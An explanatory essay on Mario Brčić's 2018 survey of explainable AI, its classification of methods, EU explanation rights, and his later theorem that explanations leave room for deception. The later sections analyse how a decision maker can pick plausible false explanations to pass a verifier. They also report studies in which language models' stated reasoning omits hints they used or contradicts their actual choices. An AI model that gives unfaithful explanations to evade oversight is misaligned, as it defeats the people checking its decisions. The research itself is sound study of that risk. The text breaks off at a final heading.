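# Mario Brčić's survey of explainable AI and his later work on the limits of explanation

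## Why the 2018 survey wanted AI systems to explain themselves

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on making the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Researchers were already working on this in the early 1970s, when they built Mycin, a prototype medical program that could show which of its rules had led to a diagnosis. This was fairly easy because people had written the rules. Machine learning systems derive their rules from data, and by the 2010s many of the best were so complicated that even their designers could not say why they reached a particular decision.

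Došilović, Brčić and Hlupić (2018) surveyed the response to this problem in a six-page paper, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which they presented that May at MIPRO, a convention on information technology and electronics in Opatija, Croatia. The paper summarises work on explanation in supervised learning, starts a discussion of the connection with artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's), and proposes directions for research. Mario Brčić is an associate professor at the University of Zagreb's Faculty of Electrical Engineering and Computing. His website lists his research fields as AI safety, decision intelligence, explainable AI, impossibility theorems and operations research.

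### One loan decision

Supervised learning means learning from labelled examples. Imagine a bank with records of 50,000 past loans. Each record holds the borrower's details (income, debts, age, address) and a label for what happened. Write xᵢ for the details of borrower i and yᵢ for the label, 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. Training searches a large family of functions for the function f that makes the average error on the old loans,

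(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

as small as possible. Here n is the number of loans and L measures how far a prediction missed the label. The bank then applies f to new applicants. Suppose f gives one of them a 31% risk of default, and the bank refuses everyone above 20%.

If a bank scores loan applicants with a short table of points, a loan officer can explain a refusal by adding up the applicant's points. But if the bank uses a neural network with millions of numerical parameters, the officer can look at every one of them and still not know why the applicant was refused. Such a model is a black box, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even when nothing about it is secret.

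Interpretability is how well a person can understand a model or its results. Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, take a similar definition from the 2018 survey. They add that many papers use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, while others distinguish them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, for instance, uses "interpretability" for models that people can understand as built and "explainability" for explanations produced afterwards.

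A local explanation covers one decision. The applicant might learn that her debts raised the estimate from 12% to 31%, and that with 4,000 euros less debt she would have had the loan. A global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour, such as how it weighs debt against income or whether it marks down whole districts. A local explanation can be true without revealing a fault in the model's overall behaviour. An applicant who learns that her address counted against her still does not know how many of her neighbours the bank turned away for the same reason.

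What counts as an explanation also depends on the listener. Krajna and colleagues cite Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who define an explanation as a fact that the listener does not know for certain and that, if true, would be an actual cause of what is being explained. Their example is a man with lung trouble who lives near a waste incinerator. A listener who already knows his address needs to be told what the particles do to lungs, while one who knows about the particles needs to be told where he lives. In the loan case, the officer knows the scoring rule and needs to be told the applicant's debts, but the applicant needs an explanation of the rule because she knows her debts well enough.

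### Trust

Došilović and colleagues name healthcare and finance as fields where people require a rationale before they will trust a model. According to an early version of Wikipedia's article *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the survey also argues that people and algorithms can cooperate only if the people trust the algorithms. To train a model to be trustworthy, someone would have to write the criteria for trust into the formula that training minimises. Accuracy can be written into a formula, like the one above, but other criteria fit only in part, for example that the model should be fair or should not rely on a coincidence in the old data. Interpretability therefore becomes an intermediate goal, because a person who can see how the model decides can check it against criteria that nobody has managed to formalise.

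The same article gives a good example of what such a check can catch. An image recognition system in 2017 had learned to identify pictures of horses by a copyright tag that happened to appear on them. The system did well by the only measure used in its training, but a person who saw that it relied on the tag would have known at once that it could not recognise a horse.

This is a sound argument for checking models, but Krajna and colleagues overstate it when they write, citing the 2018 survey, that trust "can only be achieved by explainability". Critics of XAI who reason from evidence-based medicine point out that clinicians can validate a tool by its results, even when its operators cannot understand how it works. A bank could likewise test its model on several years of new loans and come to rely on the forecasts without any explanation, though the test would not show whether the refusals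 were fair.

A worse problem is that an explanation may lead people to trust a system more than they should, and experiments give some reason to worry about this. Nizri, Azaria and Hazon tested explanations of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, on 210 people. Their algorithm split each problem into smaller games that are easy to explain in words. Participants judged the division significantly fairer with these explanations than with a general, standard one, although the rule was the same. Yang, Hausladen and colleagues compared explanations of two rules for turning votes into a public budget. For the simpler "greedy" rule, explaining the mechanism raised perceived trustworthiness, while explaining how the money was distributed across districts and topics lowered it.

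Neither experiment used a trained model, and perceived fairness is not quite the same as trust. But in both, people's opinions changed with the wording even though the rule stayed the same. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, showed people several styles of explanation for decision-making algorithms and found that the explanations improved both measured and self-reported understanding but did not change trust. Participants stayed sceptical, especially about important decisions such as graduate admissions, because they thought algorithms were too rigid to allow for exceptional cases.

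So the claim that explanations produce trust is weak, but the claim that they help people check a model holds if the explanations are faithful, meaning that they match what actually produced the decision. An unfaithful explanation that reassures people is worse than none, a possibility that Brčić later developed into a separate argument. Researchers in 2018 had little evidence on any of this. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) cites the survey when noting that few researchers had evaluated whether people understand the explanations at all.

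### Safety

In 2018 Došilović and colleagues offered their remarks on artificial general intelligence as the start of a discussion. Brčić's later papers are more definite about where explanation belongs. Juric and colleagues divide AI safety into technical AI safety, AI ethics and AI policy. They then divide technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance, a scheme borrowed from safety researchers at DeepMind. Specification defines the purpose of the system, and robustness is the design of systems that withstand disturbances. Assurance is "monitoring, understanding, and controlling" a system while it operates, and it includes explainability and interruptibility (whether people can stop a running system). Two years later, Krajna and colleagues still place explainability under assurance.

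In the bank's case, specification is the choice to minimise defaults rather than, for example, to lend fairly. Robustness is whether the model still works when a recession changes who defaults. Assurance is whether the staff can see what the model is doing and switch it off. An explanation lets someone notice a badly chosen purpose but doesn't fix it, so that person must also have the power to act.

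Juric and colleagues counted publications from 1985 to 2019 in three databases and found that interpretability, together with XAI, contributed more than any other topic to the growth of AI safety research. The count is weak evidence of how much explanations improve safety, because most of this literature is probably about ordinary applied systems like the bank's. The journal with the most technical papers in the sample was *Expert Systems with Applications*, with 249, and Juric and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to near-term uses in areas such as transport and medicine.

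The 2018 survey expresses doubt about how well explanation will work in the long term. Explanation methods cannot guarantee protection against a system that works against its users, since a harmful explanation can be wrong and still plausible. There may also be a limit to what people can understand. Some advanced concepts, such as those in future science, may be impossible to explain to humans without simplifying so far that the explanation no longer resembles the truth. The survey does not specify where that limit lies and describes its nature as not yet understood.

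They therefore rank value alignment, the work of giving AI systems goals that agree with human ones, as the most important field in the long run. They argue that a system whose goals match ours has no incentive to harm us, whereas general guarantees against a misaligned and computationally superior system are hard to get any other way. The ranking is reasonable, but we still need explanation, because finding out whether a given system's goals match ours is also a matter of assurance.

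### Regulation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, took effect on 25 May 2018, the last day of the conference in Opatija. Wikipedia's early article attributes to the survey a narrow reading of the law, in which the right to explanation covers only local interpretability, provided as a list of the features that contributed to a decision about a particular person. Under this reading, the refused applicant could learn that her debts and address had counted against her, but nothing about the model in general.

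The regulation's text left room for doubt about even that much. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, part of the preamble, which is not binding by itself. Article 22(3), which is binding, gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision, but does not mention an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

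The Court of Justice of the European Union settled what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked how the agency had reached that rating, it cited trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit was very good. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information did not match the actual profiling, which had led to the refusal.

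An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to disclose the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor and the intervals behind those values. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The Court of Justice instead held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets that standard, because few people could understand it. A national court could, however, accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, such as the sentence about 4,000 euros less debt.

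A company can no longer withhold material from a person just by invoking trade secrets. It must give the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. A national law may not impose a blanket ban on access to such material, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

The survey's reading now looks slightly too narrow. The right still arises from a single decision about one person, and a local explanation may satisfy it. But the Court describes a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and its result, and a credit agency presumably applies the same procedure to all its customers. The words "actually applied" also make it a legal requirement that the explanation be faithful to the procedure used. The customer can do little to check this herself, however, because a short statement about what would have changed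 the result does not show that the model works that way.

The GDPR right covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing, but the Court has read this broadly. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, it treated the credit score itself as the automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The rule may still not cover a decision by a loan officer who really weighs the score against other evidence.

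The EU's AI Act covers part of that gap. Its Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a human makes the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. These include systems for judging whether a person is creditworthy, except those that detect fraud, according to *New application dates high risk AI system rules* by the industry federation Leaseurope.

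The date from which Article 86 applies is not entirely clear. The Act's original *Article 113* (2024) set a general date of 2 August 2026 and made no exception for Article 86. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, both give 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems under Annex III. But another law firm, Steptoe, points out in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that obligations the amendment does not specifically address keep their old dates.

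The right in Article 86 has applied since August 2026 if the delay covers only the duties of those who supply or use high-risk systems. If the delay covers everything that depends on the high-risk category, the right begins in December 2027. Until then, a borrower who is refused a loan is better off relying on the GDPR.

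## How the survey classifies explanation methods, and how it has been used

Došilović and colleagues sort explanation methods into two groups by how they make a model understandable. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, describe these groups as "integrated (transparency-based)" and post-hoc. Integrated interpretability means building the model so that people can understand it directly. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run on the model after training.

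The division was not new. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) traces the contrast between transparency and post-hoc interpretation to Zachary Lipton's 2016 work and two other papers from 2017. But the division matches a choice the bank faces between scoring applicants with a model its loan officers can read and training whichever model predicts best, then adding explanations later.

### Models that people can read

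The survey's index terms include decision trees, the standard example of a readable model. To build one, a program starts with all 50,000 past loans and tries many yes-or-no questions, such as whether the borrower's debts exceed 15,000 euros. It keeps the question that best separates defaults from repayments, repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups, and stops at a chosen depth. The share of defaults in each final group becomes the predicted risk for new applicants assigned to that group. To explain a refusal, the officer reads out the answers that led to the applicant's group.

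A decision tree of depth 3 has at most eight final groups and fits on an index card. A tree of depth 20 can have more than a million groups, too many for anyone to take in, so it no longer provides a global explanation. It still provides a local one, because each question is clear and one applicant's path has at most 20 questions.

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez, Del Ser and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, have useful terms for this. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole computation, and decomposable if each part makes sense by itself. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the procedure that produced it. The deep tree is decomposable but not simulatable. Calling a whole family of models "transparent" is therefore a bit misleading, because a model's transparency depends so much on its size.

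Some integrated models are hybrids, which combine a readable part with a black box. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence: An Overview on Hybrid Models* (Quesada, del Jesus and González, 2024) describes the aim as combining the accuracy of black boxes with the transparency of interpretable models.

Tjoa and Guan (2019), in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, discuss a neural network that removes noise from brain scans measuring blood flow. In rough outline, its developers took an existing physiological formula that relates the scan signal to blood flow and included it in the error that training minimises, so training penalises the network when its output implies the wrong blood flow. A doctor can understand the formula and its purpose, but the network's internal representation of blood flow is as obscure as before. Tjoa and Guan also warn that the formula is a simplification,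 and that people may give it too much weight just because it is the part they can read.

Even a fully readable model can mislead. Tjoa and Guan describe a system that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals often sent these patients straight to intensive care, but the model had no variable for that. A doctor who reads the rule can see that something is missing, but might send an asthmatic patient home if they take it as medical advice.

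### The price in accuracy

Došilović and colleagues describe the lack of transparency as a problem with "many state-of-the-art models", so avoiding black boxes would often mean giving up the best-performing systems. There is a simple mathematical reason to expect some loss. Let H be the family of functions that training searches. If the bank allows only the readable functions I, which are part of H, then

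min over H of the average error ≤ min over I of the average error.

Restricting the choice of models cannot reduce the smallest possible error on the old loans. But the inequality does not apply to new loans, which are the ones the bank cares about. A larger family of models can also fit chance patterns in the old data, so a readable model sometimes predicts new loans just as well or better.

The pneumonia case shows both possibilities. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues recall that a neural network in the original project scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, scored 0.77. The score is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived. The project's researchers still rejected the network for use on patients. A readable system trained on the same data had learned the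 asthma rule, and they feared the network had learned it too, along with other errors nobody could see.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that adds up one curve for each feature and a small surface for some pairs of features. Doctors can look at every curve, and the model scored about 0.86 on pneumonia data. The nine-point loss therefore came from one particular readable model, and a better readable model removed it. This is encouraging for tables of patient or borrower data, where each column already means something to a person. It is much weaker evidence about images and text, where a single pixel or letter means almost nothing.

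### Explanations added after training

A post-hoc method does not change the model, so it does not reduce the model's accuracy, but its explanation can be less accurate. The research institute RBC Borealis describes a trade-off between fidelity and complexity, in which a simple explanation can help a user understand a model without being completely faithful to it.

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, makes this trade explicitly. To explain one refusal, the program invents many slightly altered versions of the applicant, with a little more debt or a little less income, and asks the black box to score them all. It then looks for a simple function g that makes

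Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

as small as possible. Here f is the black box, z runs over the invented applicants, and π(z) gives more weight to those who resemble the real one. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity. If g is a weighted sum of a few features, the weights are the explanation.

LIME needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation, from 2015, also uses the numbers inside a neural network. It passes the output backwards layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share, called its relevance, among the neurons that fed it in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same in every layer, so the shares that reach the input features, such as the pixels of an image, add up to the output.

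Tjoa and Guan are sceptical of relevance propagation because its rule for dividing relevance is a heuristic, and they want better evidence for it than heatmaps that seem to highlight the right object. They also cite work by Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues, who found that relevance propagation and two related methods fail on a simple linear model where the right answer is already known. This result is serious because there is little reason to trust a method on hard cases if it fails on an easy one.

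### Two applicants with the same score

Suppose the bank's risk score is f = x·y, where x is debt in tens of thousands of euros and y is the number of missed payments. Ana owes 20,000 euros and has missed three payments, while Boris owes 30,000 and has missed two, so both score 6.

Near Ana's position, (2, 3), the best linear approximation is

f ≈ 6 + 3(x − 2) + 2(y − 3).

Another 10,000 euros of debt would add 3 to her score and another missed payment would add 2, so debt looks more important. Near Boris's position, (3, 2), the weights swap:

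f ≈ 6 + 2(x − 3) + 3(y − 2).

For him, missed payments look more important. Both explanations are correct, but neither shows that the bank multiplies the two numbers. The error in Ana's explanation is (x − 2)(y − 3), which is tiny near Ana's own values but grows quickly farther away. For someone with 60,000 euros of debt and six missed payments, her formula gives 24 when the real score is 36. Averaging the two explanations gives both features a weight of 2.5 and still hides the multiplication.

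Other post-hoc methods would rate Ana's debt and missed payments as equally important. One that Tjoa and Guan list multiplies each feature's weight by its value, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 for debt and 2 × 3 = 6 for missed payments. The Shapley value, measured against a person with no debts and no missed payments, gives each feature 3, because neither raises the score without the other. So the bank could tell Ana that her debt mattered more or that the two mattered equally, depending on which method it uses. Neither statement would be false, but the bank should tell her what its method measures.

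All these explanations are post-hoc, so the division into integrated and post-hoc methods does not help here. *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models*, published the same year by Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues, has categories that fit the problem better. It separates explaining a whole model, explaining one outcome, inspecting a property of a model (for example, how its output responds to one feature) and designing a transparent model from the start. The last corresponds to integrated interpretability, and the other three divide the post-hoc group by what people want to know.

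Burkart and Huber, who limit themselves to supervised learning as the Zagreb survey does, divide post-hoc methods differently, into those that fit a readable substitute to the black box and those that generate an explanation directly. Guidotti's scheme is probably the most useful of the three for choosing a method. The Zagreb scheme is easier to remember, and it places the decision before training, when a developer first faces it.

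### Reading a language model's internals

The older vocabulary is still in use. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, cover the field "from inherent explainability to large language models". But some of the most ambitious current work, mechanistic interpretability, tries to work out the computation inside a trained network, and it is not obvious where it fits in that vocabulary. Brčić has also worked in this area, and his faculty's publication list includes a 2024 paper on steps towards mechanistic interpretability for a network that compresses EEG recordings.

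Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed one such method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They train a second network to imitate part of a language model using "features", internal signals of which only a few are active at once and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they draw a graph of the active features and how strongly each one influences the others. They then check the graph by changing features inside the original model and observing how its output changes.

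Lindsey and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered Sacramento. This result is much better evidence than a plausible heatmap, because a wrong graph would probably have predicted the wrong change.

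The method often fails, however. When the imitation network replaced the original parts, the model gave the same output in only about half of cases. For the prompt under study, the researchers make up the difference by adding correction terms that nobody can interpret. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Under the survey's division, circuit tracing is a post-hoc method because the explanation comes after the model. *Explaining Explanations in AI* instead uses transparency for how a model functions internally and post-hoc interpretation for how it behaves, which would place circuit tracing under transparency. Relevance propagation was already difficult to assign to either category in 2018, and mechanistic interpretability makes the problem hard to ignore. A classification needs to specify separately when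 an explanation is produced and what it is about.

The graphs are also local explanations, with the same weakness as Ana's. In a language model, a mechanism called attention determines which earlier words influence the current one, and the model multiplies the result with other signals. To get a graph with simple weights, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention fixed at its values for that prompt. This is like holding y at 3 and reporting that x has a weight of 3. The graph is accurate for the prompt but doesn't explain why the model attended to those words, and a different prompt may produce a different graph.

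A recent example of integrated interpretability is *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), in which Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with most of their connections set to zero. Each neuron connects to few others, so people can trace a computation by hand. For simple tasks, the part of the model that performed the task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with a similar overall error in predicting text. Gao and colleagues found that removing more connections made the models easier to read but less capable, which is the same trade-off as before. Making the models larger improved both readability and capability, but keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero connections remained difficult. Commercial language models are far larger, so a post-hoc method is still the realistic choice for them.

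### Citations and use

Rankless' *Mario Brčić*, a profile built on the open database OpenAlex, listed 655 citations for the survey as of June 2026. The profile counts only citations from papers that have themselves been cited, so the full number is higher. The survey accounts for about two thirds of Brčić's 974 citations in the profile, and his next most cited paper has 172.

These totals are rough. An earlier version of his Rankless profile listed 14 papers with 123 citations, while a later version listed 25 papers. An increase that large probably comes partly from the database matching more papers to his name. Rankless warns that its records may be incomplete and that it may misidentify authors.

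A citation count also gives every citation equal weight, however much the citing work used the survey. Tjoa and Guan cite the survey when they write that they "extend the so-called integrated interpretability" by considering models that depend on knowledge of the subject, such as the blood-flow formula. Wikipedia's early article took its argument about trust and its reading of the GDPR from the survey. Burkart and Huber use the survey less, but they describe its classification and distinguish it from other surveys by its focus on supervised learning.

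Krutský, Němeček and Peleška (2025), in *RAI at KU Leuven*, propose judging explanation methods by five criteria: whether the people affected can understand the explanation, whether auditors can, how accurately it represents the model, whether it helps anyone fix a fault, and whether the method works on the largest models. They cite the Zagreb survey once, next to a newer one, as a general reference for explanation methods, and any other survey would have served the same purpose. Many of the Zagreb survey's 655 citations are probably similar, though nobody seems to have sorted them, and even the substantial ones would not show that its classification is correct.

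Brčić's website calls the paper "a foundational reference in XAI research" and a common entry point for newcomers. The second description has some support, such as a University of Alberta reading list that includes the paper among its surveys of the field. "Foundational" is too strong, since the paper's main division came from earlier work and others soon needed finer divisions. Good timing and a length of six pages probably contributed more to its success.

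## The argument that explanations leave room for deception

The 2018 survey warned that a harmful explanation can be wrong and still plausible. Brčić and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, later developed this warning into a theorem. Their 2021 paper, *Impossibility Results in AI*, collects proofs and arguments that certain problems cannot be solved under stated assumptions, and adds three new ones. *ACM Computing Surveys* published the paper in 2023.

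They sort the results by five mechanisms. Deduction covers the limits of proof, such as Kurt Gödel's theorem that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof within a given formal system. Indistinguishability arises when a process destroys information, so no amount of data about its outputs reveals what happened inside. Induction is the problem that a finite set of observations fits many theories. Tradeoffs are conflicts between goals, as in Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting rule can have all of a short list of desirable properties. Intractability means a solution exists in principle but takes more time, memory or brainpower than anyone has.

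In their discussion of intractability, Brcic and Yampolskiy mention human limits on explanation and comprehension, citing the 2018 survey. They add that nobody seems to have researched or measured these limits well.

### Yampolskiy's two claims

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, had already made two claims about advanced AI. The first, unexplainability, is that certain decisions cannot be given an explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. The second, incomprehensibility, is that no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions. He grants that neither claim applies to simple systems, such as a program for tic-tac-toe.

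His example is a mortgage model that uses 100 facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists all 100 facts and every weight in the network would be useless, while one that names the top two leaves out 98 others that also contributed. He generalises this with an argument about data compression. An explanation has to be shorter than the model but keep everything relevant to the decision. There are 2ᴺ strings of N bits and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without loss. He also treats decisions as mathematical conjectures and explanations as their proofs. Since some true conjectures have no proof, he concludes that some decisions have no explanation.

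Both arguments are hard to accept for a real model. The counting argument shows that some strings resist compression, but not that a trained model is one of them. A short explanation of a single decision can also be exactly true. If the refusal would have stood whatever values the other 98 facts took, the top two account for it completely. The argument from proofs confuses explaining what led to a decision with proving that the decision was right. If a bank's model refuses someone because of a programming error, an engineer can explain the refusal fully, even though nobody can prove it correct.

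Brcic and Yampolskiy also criticize the claims, even though Yampolskiy made them. Their table marks both claims as unproven because they treat an explanation as a proof, and in the text they add that Yampolskiy never defined what accuracy is measured against.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, supply a definition. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute the probability of every output the AI might give, to any precision. Apart from small terms, they prove that

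−log Q(y | x) + |e| ≥ C(y | x).

Here Q(y | x) is the probability that the AI gives to the correct output y for input x, and |e| is the length of the explanation in bits. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. The explanation reveals the AI's probabilities, and about −log Q(y | x) more bits are enough to identify y. Together they form a program that produces y from x, so their total length can't be much less than C(y | x). If the correct output is complex and the AI is good at producing it, the explanation must therefore be long.

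This limit matters for systems that write text or generate images. It hardly applies to the bank, because a loan decision is a single bit and a program that prints "refuse" is tiny. Suzuki and Wang also leave partly faithful explanations to future work, and recommend explaining only the behaviour that matters for a given use. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) is closer to the bank's problem. It proves that any explanation much simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs, though a local explanation can be much simpler and still accurate over the range it covers.

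A short global explanation has to leave something out, and whoever writes it can choose what. Brcic and Yampolskiy's theorem is about how a dishonest party can exploit that choice.

### The unfairness of explainability

They divide the process into three roles. A decision maker (DM) makes a decision D, an explainer E produces an explanation A, and a verifier V accepts or rejects the decision after reading A. At the bank, these could be the credit model, the software that explains it, and a regulator.

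According to Brcic and Yampolskiy, the only perfectly correct explanation of a decision is the execution trace, the complete record of the computation that produced it. The verifier can't follow the trace and so needs an explainer. The explainer must offer something simpler, and several simpler accounts usually fit the decision.

Write C for the verifier's verdict. The malignant gain f(D, C) is what the decision maker earns when the verifier accepts a harmful decision because its explanation looks good. If the decision maker explains itself, it can choose the decision and the explanation together, and aims for

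max over D and A of f(D, V(A)).

If a separate explainer infers the explanation, the decision maker controls only the decision:

max over D of f(D, V(E(DM, D))).

The first maximum is at least as large as the second if the decision maker can offer any explanation that E would have given. A separate explainer therefore can't increase the best possible gain from deception, and may well reduce it.

Theorem 1, which Brcic and Yampolskiy call the "unfairness of explainability", has two parts:

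- (a) Without the execution trace or an equivalent, the verifier cannot tell consistent explanations of the decisions apart.
- (b) The decision maker's malignant gain increases as its models of f, E and V improve.

They offer only a proof sketch, and their table marks the theorem as proven but not rigorously. For (a), they note that many different models could have produced any set of decisions. They then appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all methods of learning from data do equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. Without further assumptions, a verifier has no basis for preferring one explanation over another, so a harmless explanation can be given for a harmful decision.

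For (b), the argument starts with a decision maker that has no information about f, E or V. All its strategies would do about equally well on average. But building a decision maker for a particular task gives it information about what people want and will accept, which it can use to deceive them. If the explainer is separate, the decision maker also needs a good model of the explainer.

### Six loan decisions

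Suppose a lender refuses three low-income applicants from one district, Northside, and accepts three high-income applicants from elsewhere. The lender says that it refuses people with low incomes. A regulator suspects that it refuses people from Northside. Four rules based on income and district fit all six decisions:

| Applicant | Low income | From Northside | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
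| Low income, Northside (three seen) | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| High income, elsewhere (three seen) | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| High income, Northside (not seen) | accept | refuse | accept | refuse |
| Low income, elsewhere (not seen) | refuse | accept | accept | refuse |

The income rule and the district rule give different results for a high-income applicant from Northside. Also testing a low-income applicant from elsewhere is enough to identify which of the four rules the lender uses.

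With k yes-or-no features there are 2ᵏ kinds of applicant, and after the regulator has seen decisions on m of them, 2^(2ᵏ − m) possible rules still fit. With ten features and 100 kinds seen, that is 2⁹²⁴ rules. Any unseen kind of applicant would be accepted under exactly half of these rules, so a regulator who thought them all equally likely would have learned nothing about that kind. Real regulators consider simple rules more likely, which helps, but a dishonest lender can choose a simple false rule.

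Suppose the lender gains 10 if the regulator accepts a deception and nothing if the regulator rejects it. If the regulator accepts the income story with probability 0.4, the expected gain is 4. A lender that learns what the regulator finds convincing might raise the probability to 0.9 and the expected gain to 9. This is an example of part (b), although the gain doesn't have to increase. If the regulator already believes everything, the lender has nothing useful to learn.

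Penalties also affect the expected gain from deception. With a fine of 10 for each rejected deception, the expected gain is −2 if the probability of acceptance is 0.4 and 8 if it is 0.9. The fine would have to exceed 90 to make deception unprofitable at 0.9.

### What a verifier can do

Taken literally, part (a) is too strong. The regulator could tell the income rule from the district rule by testing one new applicant, without an execution trace. The proof sketch supports the weaker claim that a verifier with no other information cannot tell apart explanations that fit every decision seen so far. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) had already proved that a single explanation cannot expose a dishonest provider but paired test cases can.

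But finding the right cases can be difficult. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied an auditor who does not trust the company and receives a random sample of cases, each with its decision and a local explanation. Each explanation gives a region around the case and a simple rule that should match the model there. To check the rule, the auditor needs other cases from the same region. They proved that the auditor needs more data as the regions get smaller, and the regions often shrink exponentially as the number of features grows.

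For example, suppose an explanation applies only to people who fall in the same half of the population as the customer on each of 20 independent features. About one applicant in a million qualifies, so a random sample of 50,000 loans has about a 5% chance of including one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations in this way, but that an auditor with more access to the model might. Much of the difficulty comes from the random sampling, because a regulator who can submit invented applicants could copy the customer's file, change only the district and see whether the lender still refuses.

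*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) shows how informative such interventions can be. The language model Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30, so the names had caused the error. An AI agent also had to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. It did no better with any of three tools for reading the model's internals than with the transcript alone. The agent could not alter the internals, so this result is not evidence against methods that do.

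Brcic and Yampolskiy think that the limits of deduction prevent verification from giving 100% guarantees of safety, but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". They leave open how much assurance is enough, and how many harmful decisions a plausible explanation of a given maximum complexity can cover. Theorem 1 shows that deception is possible, but researchers have to measure how often explanations mislead.

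### Do language models give their real reasons?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a language model's explanation of one answer helps predict its answer to a similar question. They gave 18 models questions with two possible answers from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked them to explain their answers. Five language models then predicted each model's answer to a similar question, once with the explanation and once without. The test used 7,000 pairs of questions in total.

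If accuracy is a₀ without the explanation and a₁ with it, the score is

(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀).

A rise from 70% to 79% gives 0.09/0.30, or 30%, which means the explanations removed a net 30% of the errors. The scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so explanations helped for every model, though most errors remained.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced the explanations with ones from a different model that had given the same answer. For the leading models in each family, the replacements scored 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a sensible explanation that another model can also give, and only about 2 to 4 percentage points come from having the model explain its own answer. This is encouraging for separate explainers, which also give a dishonest decision maker less control over the explanation.

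All five predictors were wrong for about 6% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on and killing four men or swerving and killing four women. It drove on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. The principle was a plausible explanation of that choice, but when the researchers swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 contradicted it by swerving.

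An earlier paper, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, had less encouraging results. Researchers gave models hints and checked whether their written reasoning mentioned the hints they used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The two findings are compatible, because an explanation can predict most similar cases and still omit an important cause. But Mayne and colleagues studied models with no clear incentive to mislead anyone, and they say it is unknown how their results relate to malicious settings.

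### An experiment with private thoughts

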